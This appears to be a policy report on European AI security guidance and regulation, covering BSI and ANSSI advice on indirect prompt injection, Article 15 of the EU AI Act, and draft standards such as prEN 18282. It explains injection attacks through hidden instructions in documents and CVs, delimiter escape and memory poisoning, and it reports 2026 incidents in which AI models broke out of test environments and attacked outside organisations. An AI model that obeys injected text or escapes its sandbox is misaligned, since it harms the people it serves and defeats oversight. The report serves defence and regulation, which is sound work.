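Germany's BSI issued a public warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (July 2023), two and a half years before ETSI's report on generative AI. The warning called indirect prompt injection an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications, which implies that companies should not wait for a patch.

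BSI also published a general paper on generative AI in May 2023. In the second version, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) moved the countermeasures for language models into one chapter because some of them work against several risks. They also added a table that matches countermeasures to risks. ENISA's 2021 annexes contain similar tables for older kinds of models.

In April 2024, France's ANSSI issued its own recommendations for generative AI. Among other things, it advised organisations to limit automatic actions by systems that process inputs the organisation does not control, such as emails. This advice directly addresses the council's problem because it covers systems that read untrusted text and can also take actions.

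The two agencies then wrote a joint paper on applying "zero trust" to language models. Zero trust means that no part of a system relies on another just because both are inside the same network. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the main advice: limit the system's access rights, make its decisions transparent, and keep critical decisions under human supervision. For the council, these principles could lead to a design like this:

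1. A separate program, not the model, checks which application the officer may see.
2. The model receives that application and no other files.
3. When the model asks to take an action, the program compares it with a list of actions allowed for the task.
4. If the action would send something outside the council or change the status of an application, the program waits for the officer's approval.
5. The program records the request, the document and the action, so that the council can later find out what went wrong.

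The model may still follow the hidden text and try to email the objections, but the program will block the email or require the officer's approval. The officer needs to see the recipient and the attachments, not just a button marked "Allow". Approval requests also have to be rare, because somebody who confirms 200 harmless actions a day will probably confirm the 201st without reading it.

BSI published its most detailed advice on these attacks in November 2025. Its guide uses "evasion" more broadly than ENISA did and includes prompt injection. According to the summary in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), BSI classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goal, how the malicious text is disguised and where it enters the system. BSI drew on public sources, so the guide's contribution is to organise known methods.

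Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* explains that the guide is for developers and IT managers who run a model trained by another company. This is a sensible choice because these readers cannot retrain a model such as GPT, but they can decide what input it receives and what it is allowed to do.

ayedo's *BSI*, a blog post by a technology vendor, describes a basic set of measures from the guide: minimal privileges for the model, labels on data, and structured prompts. A structured prompt keeps the parts of the input apart, for instance by putting markers around the applicant's document and telling the model to treat everything between them as data. If the applicant knows the closing marker, they can write it into the document and put their instruction after it. The council can prevent this with a random marker for each document. Eight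 characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits give 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possibilities.

Even if nobody can guess the marker, the model still reads the text between the markers and may follow instructions in it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences tested, including special instructions in the prompt.

BSI also recommends filters that look for malicious text before and after the model processes it. Suppose the council receives 10,000 documents a year and ten contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will raise about 109 alarms, of which nine are real. That is about two alarms a week, which one person can check. A company that processes 10,000 documents an hour would need a far more accurate filter, or it would have to block some harmless documents automatically.

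BSI warned that there is no single "bullet proof" solution and that agents are especially at risk, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. Like ENISA in 2021, BSI expects its measures to make attacks harder and reduce the damage. BSI has better grounds for this expectation, because restricting permissions does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

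### How often does it happen?

European incident figures do not yet show how much these attacks matter in practice. ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2025* analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. It states that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of social engineering (attacks that trick people) by early 2025. That figure covers criminals' use of AI to write convincing messages, not how often anyone attacks an AI system.

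The same email can be both an attack that uses AI and an attack on AI. For example, a criminal might use a chatbot to write a fake invoice and add a hidden instruction for the recipient's AI assistant. If an employee pays the invoice, the incident is an attack that uses AI, and it is also an attack on AI if the assistant forwards the employee's files. A form with a single box for "AI involved" would not record which kind of attack occurred.

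Successful prompt injections are also hard to recognise. When the council's assistant emails the objections to the applicant, the mail server records an ordinary message from an authorised account. The council may report a data leak and blame the officer. Unless somebody examines the document the assistant had just read, the incident will not be recorded as an attack on AI. A low number of reports would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

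A common format for reporting incidents could help, and ETSI lists two documents on an "AI Common Incident Expression", one for a general framework and one for a data container. To be useful here, a report should at least record whether AI was the attacker's tool or target, where the malicious text came from, and which permissions the system had.

### Covered, implied and missing

ETSI's 2026 report clearly describes indirect prompt injection, and the German and French guidance gives practical countermeasures. All of these texts are advisory. In EN 304 223, the only European Standard among them, a company's duty to defend against the attack comes only from general provisions, mainly those on adversarial attacks and permissions.

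The general wording works less well when several agents cooperate. Suppose the council uses one agent to read applications and another to send email. Each has only the permissions it needs, so each appears to satisfy 5.1.2-6. But if the first agent copies the hidden instruction into its summary, the second may carry it out. The risk assessment required by the same provision should cover what the two agents can do together, though the standard does not state this explicitly.

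An attack can also plant false instructions in an agent's memory. A hidden line in a builder's document might cause the council's assistant to save a note that the builder never has to supply a site plan. Deleting the document would not delete the note, and the assistant could follow it for months. The standard recommends that System Operators be able to restore a "known good state", which would remove the note if the council had kept a copy of the memory from before the attack. The council would need to know when the attack happened to choose the right copy.

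EN 304 223 has no provisions on separating trusted instructions from outside text, reducing an agent's permissions after it reads such text, or requiring approval before irreversible actions. Companies that want these protections have to take them from the national guidance or write them into their contracts.

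## How did this work reach the EU AI Act's duty of robustness?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand several of the attacks that ENISA and ETSI had catalogued, but there is little direct evidence that the two bodies' reports shaped its wording. A Commission expert group had warned of data poisoning in 2019, before either body published on the subject. The Act also classes resistance to attack as cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for resistance to accidents.

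The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Some of the best-known examples of attacks concern systems outside Article 15. The Act leaves cars to vehicle-safety law, so the article does not directly apply to a car that misreads a stop sign. The Act also excludes fraud detection from its high-risk uses in finance, so Article 15 covers a model that scores a bank's loan applicants but not one that flags suspicious transfers. An X-ray classifier will usually be high-risk because it is a medical device.

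### Accuracy, faults and feedback loops

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the system to maintain "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the buyer can expect. EN 304 223 doesn't require this. The Act doesn't specify how to express these levels, however, so a provider might write "tested against adversarial examples" without describing how strong the attacks were.

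Paragraph 4 of Article 15 covers robustness. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. For example, an X-ray classifier should still work if the hospital buys a new machine that produces slightly brighter images. The provider may use backups or fail-safe plans, such as sending every image to a radiologist when the classifier stops responding. A backup model helps less against an attacker, because an adversarial example built for one model often fools another.

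The same paragraph deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a bank lends only to people who, according to its model, have at least an 85% chance of repaying. The model estimates 80% for people from one town, although 90% of them would repay. Because the bank refuses them all, it collects no repayment records from the town, and retraining doesn't correct the error. Lending to 100 of them as a test would reveal it, since about 90 would repay rather than the predicted 80.

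The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that a model that never changes can also cause a loop by altering how people behave. They argue that the provider may still have to address this loop under the general duty of accuracy.

### The attacks that Article 15 names

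Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they are used, what they produce or how well they work. It then lists attacks and weaknesses for which providers need technical measures. In a system that ranks job applicants, they might look like this:

| Term in the Act | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | An intruder relabels rejected CVs as successful hires |
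| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | A downloaded language model contains a backdoor that favours CVs with a certain phrase |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | An applicant rewords a CV until an unsuitable application scores highly |
| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined | An outsider works out whether somebody's application was in the training data |
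| Model flaws | Not defined | Perhaps a weakness that makes another attack possible |

Nolte and colleagues suggest the reading of "model flaws" given in the last row. The term fits awkwardly in this list because a flaw in ordinary software is usually a programmer's mistake, whereas adversarial examples work even on models without such mistakes.

The Act does not name prompt injection, but the opening sentence of paragraph 5 should cover an applicant's hidden instruction to "rank this CV first", because the instruction alters the system's output. This holds even if a model that follows an instruction has not strictly made a "mistake". It is less clear whether the applicant is an "unauthorised third party", because the employer invited applicants to upload CVs. The sensible reading is that permission to submit a CV does not include permission to control the ranking. ENISA's example of a malicious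 radiologist is harder, because the radiologist is authorised to label the training images.

Providers must take measures against the listed attacks "where appropriate". A provider that trains a model only on public weather records, for example, has little reason to defend against membership inference. The phrase does not generally allow providers to skip measures to save money, and Article 15, unlike EN 304 223, does not mention the cost of controls. But the provider is the first to judge what is appropriate, and the Act contains no figure that an authority could cite if it disagreed.

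Recital 76 explains the purpose of the cybersecurity duty. Recitals do not create duties, but they help courts and authorities interpret the articles. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, the recital lists data poisoning, adversarial attacks and membership inference, which helps explain the undefined term "confidentiality attacks". It also covers weaknesses in a system's other digital assets and in the computers and networks it runs on. A provider who secured the hiring model but left the CV database open to the internet would therefore have failed to meet part of the duty.

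Nolte and colleagues propose deciding whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining the same system with hand-written rules in place of the model. If the vulnerability disappears, it is AI-specific. A stolen administrator's password would still work, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. The test gives odd results for white text hidden in a CV. A rule-based program that counts keywords would ignore a hidden instruction but could still be fooled by 50 hidden keywords, so the trick is AI-specific only in some forms. In practice, the provider has to stop both kinds of hidden text.

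### The system or the model?

The JRC, the Commission's science service, analysed the cybersecurity requirement in September 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation. In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, Junklewitz and colleagues concluded that the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, not directly to the models inside it. They also concluded that a provider should assess the system's security risks and then combine ordinary cybersecurity with controls made for AI.

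Under this reading, a provider can meet the duty even though nobody can make a model fully resistant to attack. Suppose an intruder's altered X-rays fool a classifier 40% of the time. If the system also checks each file for the scanner's digital signature, and this stops 95% of the altered files, the intruder succeeds only 2% of the time (0.40 × 0.05). But an intruder who takes over the scanner can alter images before it signs them, so the success rate goes back to 40%. A provider who relies on controls around the model therefore has to work out which attackers can get past them.

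Junklewitz and colleagues also recognised that, even with this approach, some high-risk systems built on newer AI techniques may be unable to comply unless their designers find additional controls that demonstrably work. The duty could therefore keep a product off the market, which no ENISA report could do. The council chatbot in the previous section illustrates the problem, although it might not count as high-risk. If it has to read strangers' documents and send email without human approval, there may be no reliable way to secure it.

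Nolte and colleagues agree that the duty concerns the whole system, but they argue that the provider must assess each component separately, including each model, and then combine the results. For the X-ray system, the JRC's approach would let the provider concentrate on the 2%, while the approach of Nolte and colleagues would also require it to report the 40%. The 40% is the more useful figure for a hospital whose scanner has been hacked.

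### How much is "appropriate"?

Lawyers and engineers use "robustness" differently. In machine-learning research, the word includes resistance to adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues conclude that in Article 15 it covers only problems with unintentional causes, such as noise or a new scanner, while deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity. However, Recital 27 describes "technical robustness" as including resilience to attempts to alter a system's use or performance, probably because its drafters were summarising an older text.

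The distinction also conflicts with the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyber threat includes accidents. A company can use a certificate under that act to show that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. So an accidental failure can count as a cybersecurity problem for the certificate and a robustness problem under Article 15.

The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", in a paragraph that does not mention cybersecurity. Rankings such as RobustBench measure what researchers call robustness, which the Act treats as resistance to cyberattack. The Commission could support such a ranking under the catch-all phrase, though the paragraph does not clearly require it to.

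The required level is also unclear. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attacks, and Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower. They explain the difference by saying that providers have more control over faults than over attackers. That is reasonable for a crash in the provider's own software, but the provider has no more control over faults caused by a hospital's new scanner than over an attack.

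A provider has to consider a system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art when determining the level for that system. The Act also allows for some remaining risk, which Nolte and colleagues interpret as recognizing that complex models cannot resist every attack. They call for standards and Commission guidelines to define the level, but leave the thresholds to later work.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Researchers often measure robustness by how much accuracy falls under attack. A model that drops from 94% to 74% loses 20 percentage points, while one that drops from 60% to 55% loses five. The second looks four times as robust but makes more mistakes both with and without an attack. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which companies pick whichever measure makes their model look best, so a provider should report accuracy before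 and after the attack.

Another criticism is that Article 15 requires organisational measures, such as staff training and access rules, for robustness but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. By comparison, 11 of ENISA's 37 controls are organisational. According to iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, also covers organisational solutions.

### Did ENISA and ETSI shape the wording?

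In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The Commission outlined possible legal requirements in a White Paper in February 2020, and in July the group published an assessment list, a questionnaire for companies. ENISA published its threat catalogue in December 2020, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

| Text | Where it deals with attacks | What it names |
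|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines, April 2019 | Technical robustness and safety | Data poisoning, model leakage, attacks on software and hardware |
| White Paper, February 2020 | Robustness and accuracy | "Overt attacks" and subtler manipulation of data or algorithms |
| Assessment list, July 2020 | Technical robustness and safety | Data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion |
| ENISA's catalogue, December 2020 | Threats to integrity, availability and confidentiality, from which it derives effects on robustness | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, backdoors, membership inference and dozens more |
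| Proposed Article 15, April 2021 | Cybersecurity | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws |
| Final Article 15, June 2024 | Cybersecurity | The three in the proposal, plus model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks |

Recital 27 of the Act refers to the expert group's guidelines by name, so the group's influence is well documented. The Act also kept some of the White Paper's wording. The White Paper called for systems that can deal with "errors or inconsistencies" throughout their life, and Article 15 requires resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". The main change in the 2021 proposal was to separate attacks from robustness, which Nolte and colleagues found no earlier official Commission text had done.

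ENISA wrote in 2020 that its own work programme and the White Paper had "brought about the need" for it to study AI security. It also took the AI-specific properties in its catalogue, such as transparency and accountability, from the expert group's assessment list. Similar wording in the catalogue and the Act may therefore come from the expert group.

Most of the evidence for influence in the other direction is of contact between the institutions. DG CONNECT, the Commission department that drafted the Act, observed ENISA's working group, as did the JRC and ETSI. In December 2021, eight months after the Act was proposed, ENISA described itself as "providing key input for future policies" and taking part in a dialogue with the Commission on regulation. This is the agency's description of its own importance, but the contacts it mentions were real. Ronan Hamon of the JRC, for instance, worked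 on the 2021 driving study with ENISA and on the JRC's 2023 analysis of the Act.

The catalogue probably came too late to shape the proposal's basic design. ENISA published it in mid-December 2020, when an internal review board already had the Commission's impact assessment for the law. But the Commission still had four months to change the wording, and officials who attended the working group could have seen drafts of the catalogue earlier.

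The phrase that most suggests ENISA's influence is in Recital 76, which describes how attackers can use "AI specific assets", such as training data and trained models. ENISA had built its whole catalogue around assets. But "asset" is a standard word in security risk management, and the expert group's guidelines had already described attacks on data, models and infrastructure.

The names of the attacks are even weaker evidence, because researchers were writing about "adversarial examples" and "evasion" by 2013, and everybody involved drew on their papers. A shared unusual term would be more convincing, but neither ENISA's "oracle" attacks nor ETSI's "model stealing" appears in Article 15.

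Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, lengthened the list during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) marks additions to the Commission's text in bold italics. The proposal required measures to "prevent and control for" attacks, and the final version also requires providers to detect, respond to and resolve them. Negotiators also added membership inference to the recital. They may have taken it from ENISA or ETSI, which had both described it by then, but it had been common in privacy research since 2017.

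Other groups gave similar advice. A task force at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, met from autumn 2019 to March 2021 with eight EU institutions among its members. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021) reported its recommendations, which included adversarial training and certification coordinated by ENISA. Nineta Polemi, a member of ENISA's working group, reviewed a draft of the report. The task force also advised the EU to aim for "reliable" rather than "trustworthy" AI in its standards, but the Act kept "trustworthy".

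ENISA and ETSI probably helped make officials familiar with these attacks, but no public document shows that a particular phrase in Article 15 came from either body. Their formal role begins after the law's adoption. Under Recital 78, the Commission should cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI systems, and Article 67 gives both bodies permanent seats on a forum that advises on how to apply the Act.

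### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another 2024 law, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices. Some of these products are also high-risk AI systems. A hiring program that a company installs on its own computers would normally be both. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so it would not apply to the X-ray classifier.

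If a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, authorities treat it as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its EU declaration of conformity shows this. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the AI Act still governs accuracy and robustness.

The European Commission's *Recital 77* largely prevents providers from using this shortcut to avoid considering attacks on the model. It adds that the product's risk assessment should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities "such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks", as well as risks to fundamental rights where relevant. The maker of the hiring program would therefore need to assess hidden text in CVs as well as weak passwords.

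Taylor Wessing argues that the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical content to the AI Act's open-ended term "cybersecurity". This is true for ordinary software, where the requirements include access control, secure default settings and security updates. The requirements fit machine learning models less well. For example, products must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Adversarial examples are a known weakness of nearly every image classifier, so a strict reading would keep most such classifiers off the market. A provider would have to argue that attackers could not exploit the weakness in practice, which depends on how strong an attacker the provider assumes.

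For a product covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act's procedure for checking conformity normally applies. In some cases, this procedure allows the provider to do the check itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 78* includes an exception meant to prevent weaker checks on products that the Cyber Resilience Act counts as critical, such as smart-meter gateways, which connect electricity meters to the supplier's network.

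### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could significantly affect things like public health, safety or the EU market. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

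Article 55 gives providers of these models four main duties:

- evaluate the model, including by documented adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with "an adequate level of cybersecurity"

Adversarial testing here means attacking the model to find out what it can be made to do. The evaluation must reflect the state of the art. A company that tried only a fixed list of old jailbreaks would struggle to meet this condition, because adaptive attacks had broken so many defences by the end of 2025.

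The cybersecurity duty covers theft of the model, accidental leaks and ways around its safety measures. Nolte and colleagues noticed that the Act has no matching duty of robustness, so makers of general-purpose models do not have to ensure that their models cope with noisy data. They also asked whether "adequate" protection is a lower standard than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. The French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use one word for both, so the difference in English is probably accidental.

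Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted one for the Commission, which published it in July 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that signed. Its safety and security chapter requires a company to define which attackers its security measures should stop, including outsiders and insiders, a step that EN 304 223 lacks. The code also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. A company that neither follows an approved code nor meets a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to *Article 55, EU AI Act*.

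### Enforcement to December 2026

National authorities will enforce Article 15, but a 2026 amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Earlier that year, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. ENISA was supporting the same Commission department, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

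The procedural rules for evaluating models and imposing fines entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission used its new powers for the first time that month, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

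Two incidents over the summer gave these demands some urgency. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the Commission asked developers whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of.

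On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the rules.

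The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. In the Commission's favour, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. That duty would mean little if it started only at release. But it applies to providers of models on the EU market, so the outcome may depend on whether the escaped models were already on sale or were close enough to models that were.

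These cases, in which models attacked outsiders, have little to do with the attacks that ENISA and ETSI catalogued, in which outsiders poison, fool or copy a model. The code of practice is more relevant because its security measures include sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. ENISA's 2021 list of 37 controls includes no comparable measure.

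## Which standards will say what that duty means in practice?

By December 2026, no harmonised standard explained how to meet Article 15. CEN and CENELEC had published a standard on quality management and consulted national bodies on a cybersecurity draft, but work on robustness was well behind. Providers of hiring systems or X-ray classifiers still have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" resistance to attack means.

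### From request to presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard normally goes through eight steps:

1. The Commission drafts a request and obtains the opinion of a committee of national governments.
2. The standards bodies accept or refuse the request.
3. Experts write a draft, with an annex showing which legal duties each part covers.
4. National standards bodies invite comments on the draft and vote on it. This is the public enquiry.
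5. The experts deal with the comments, and the national bodies vote on the final text.
6. The standards bodies publish the standard.
7. The Commission checks it against the request and the law.
8. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission's check is meant to be substantive, so publication by CEN and CENELEC does not guarantee that a standard will be cited.

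One AI standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in announcing that "This standard changes everything". The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning a provider's procedures for developing, checking and documenting its products. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows it is presumed to conform to Article 17 but not to Article 15, so its procedures could be excellent while its classifier is still easy to fool.

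### What ENISA found in 2023

ENISA reviewed the available standards in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (March 2023), before the Act was final. The report distinguishes two senses of cybersecurity. The narrow sense is protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes. The broad sense also includes features that make a system trustworthy, such as data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy and transparency.

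ENISA mainly used the narrow sense but argued that the two senses overlap. For example, a recruiter who reads a sample of the CVs that a hiring system rejects, perhaps to catch unfair decisions, might also notice that an attacker has tampered with the model.

ENISA's main finding was that general standards can reduce some of the risks if someone explains how to apply them to AI. Its examples were ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, and ISO 9001, on managing quality. AI is largely software, so ENISA reasoned that "what is applicable to software could be applicable to AI", as *ENISA explores cybersecurity of AI and standardisation* (2023) quotes it. For instance, existing standards deal with data manipulation, but an engineer may not realise that the same measures apply to data poisoning, which is a form of data manipulation.

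This argument works better for poisoning than for evasion, where the attacker may not manipulate any stored data at all. ENISA recognised several such gaps:

- An organisation, not an AI system, complies with ISO/IEC 27001. A certificate can show that a company controls access to its training images, but not that its classifier withstands altered X-rays.
- Existing standards did not fully cover the origin and history of data and models.
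- They lacked reliable measures and tests for features particular to machine learning, including robustness.
- Research on evasion and some other attacks was not mature enough for complete standards.
- No standards covered the skills and tools of the people who would assess AI systems under the Act.

ENISA recommended a common vocabulary, including a classification of attacks, and technical guidance on applying software standards to AI. It wanted committees on AI and on cybersecurity to work together so that a standard on data quality, for example, would also cover poisoning. It also recommended analysing each system's risks separately and developing standards for particular sectors where necessary.

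Another reason a company can't simply rely on its ISO certificates is that international management standards usually start from risks to the organisation, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* therefore called for standards that address risks to people and apply to the AI product itself.

### What the Commission requested

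The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and replaced that request after the Act became law. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, had 18 published standards and 35 in preparation by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), though many of these are not for the Act.

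The request separates robustness from cybersecurity, as the Act does, but gives little technical direction on either. The standards must cover every element of the relevant paragraph of Article 15, and the cybersecurity standard must also take account of the Cyber Resilience Act.

The general instructions are more useful. They require a harmonised standard to include, where applicable, testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", which EN 304 223 lacks for resistance to attack. The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as consolidated knowledge that practitioners accept as good practice, and which need not include experimental research.

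This definition should keep unproven defences out of the standards. But attackers can use a method published last month, so a provider that tests only against the attacks in a standard will miss newer ones. A standard can partly solve this by requiring testers to look for new attacks instead of giving them a list of attacks to try.

### The cybersecurity draft

JTC 21's draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is dated May 2026. It is meant for high-risk systems, though providers of other systems may also use it, and it covers only vulnerabilities, threats and risks that are specific to AI. Ordinary cybersecurity still applies but is outside the standard's scope, so following the standard would not show, for example, that a provider had protected its CV database with a strong password.

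The draft takes a provider through a sequence much like ENISA's. For a system that ranks job applicants, it might go like this:

| Step in the draft | What the provider might do |
|---|---|
| Determine the circumstances | Record who can upload CVs and what the employer does with the ranking |
| Identify vulnerabilities and threats | Note that the model reads strangers' text, and that applicants may hide instructions in it |
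| Determine the relevant risks | Estimate how likely this is and whom it would harm |
| Select measures | Compare the visible text with the text the model receives |
| Verify and test | Have testers try to push unsuitable CVs to the top |
| Document | Keep the results and tell employers about remaining weaknesses |

The draft has separate measures for each of the five items that Article 15 names, from data poisoning to model flaws. It sorts the measures by the Act's verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. In the draft, a "control" measure limits the consequences of an attack, such as by requiring a recruiter's approval before the system rejects anybody. ENISA's reports use "control" more broadly.

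Some of the draft's definitions settle questions that the Act leaves open. Confidentiality attacks include membership inference, model inversion, model extraction and the theft of hidden system prompts. Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, such as by planting a false document in an archive. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a section on threats to generative models. Because it names these attacks, they are harder for a provider to overlook than under the general wording of EN 304 223.

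An adversarial example, by contrast, must involve a "small perturbation", so the term does not cover a case where an applicant rewrites half a CV to fool the model. The draft's definition of model evasion does cover this case, because it includes any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

The definition of cybersecurity risk is more worrying because one of its notes, based on an ISO standard, describes harm "to an organization". If a poisoned model wrongly rejects 200 applicants, the employer may lose very little, but the applicants lose a chance of a job. The draft's introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its general definition of risk is not limited to organisations. JTC 21 should make the note consistent with both. It could also correct a cross-reference that sends readers looking for "membership inference" to a definition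 of inference as reasoning from premises.

The testing chapter covers what testers should assume attackers know and what result is acceptable, both of which are missing from EN 304 223. How much this helps will depend on who chooses the assumptions and the pass mark. One provider might assume that applicants know nothing about the model, while another might give its testers full access. The draft's goal is an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, so providers will probably have to choose criteria for their own systems and justify them.

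A loose criterion would matter more here than in EN 304 223, because once the Commission cites this standard, an authority that thinks a provider tested against attackers who were too weak would have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as it can justify them in its technical documentation. This is sensible because a defence that works for small images may be useless for a language model. But a provider might use the exception to avoid an expensive test, so assessors should ask for evidence that the alternative works.

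iTeh Standards, an online standards shop, dates the start of the enquiry to 7 May 2026 and planned publication to 12 January 2027. In Germany the public could comment until 15 July, according to the national standards body, DIN. The result of the enquiry doesn't appear to be public. If the Commission takes as long over this standard as it did over EN 18286, it will cite it in mid-April 2027.

### Robustness falls behind

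According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in the second part of prEN 18229, a "trustworthiness framework". It later changed the subject of that part to transparency, though a newer DIN entry still has the old title above a description of the new content. Accuracy has moved to a fourth part, for which DIN opened a German project on 4 August 2026.

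It is harder to tell where European work on robustness stands. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list includes no European draft on it, but the list names only about half of the committee's unfinished work. The published international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. JTC 21 could draw on the series, but the Commission allows this only where an international standard is compatible with the Act. The series does not give a presumption of conformity by itself.

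| Subject | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft after public consultation; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | In preparation |
| Robustness | No separate draft on the July list | Unclear |

The Commission's current request expires on 28 February 2027. The cybersecurity standard should appear about seven weeks earlier if it stays on schedule. The standards on accuracy and robustness almost certainly won't be ready before the request expires, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

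The gap also affects who may check a product. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, they may do so only if harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications cover all the Act's main technical requirements. Until one of these covers robustness, manufacturers cannot use this option for such products. Providers of hiring systems can assess their own systems with or without a standard.

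### Where ETSI stands

The European Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards but included it in the request for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, as the title of *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) shows.

A provider can include its EN 304 223 test reports in the evidence for Article 15 of the AI Act, but it has to argue that the tests were good enough because the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

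JTC 21 must take ETSI's work into account "where appropriate", particularly on cybersecurity and testing, and CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission on how they did so. They must also try to arrange cooperation with ETSI. National standards bodies also connect the two, because they endorse ETSI's European Standards and send delegates to JTC 21.

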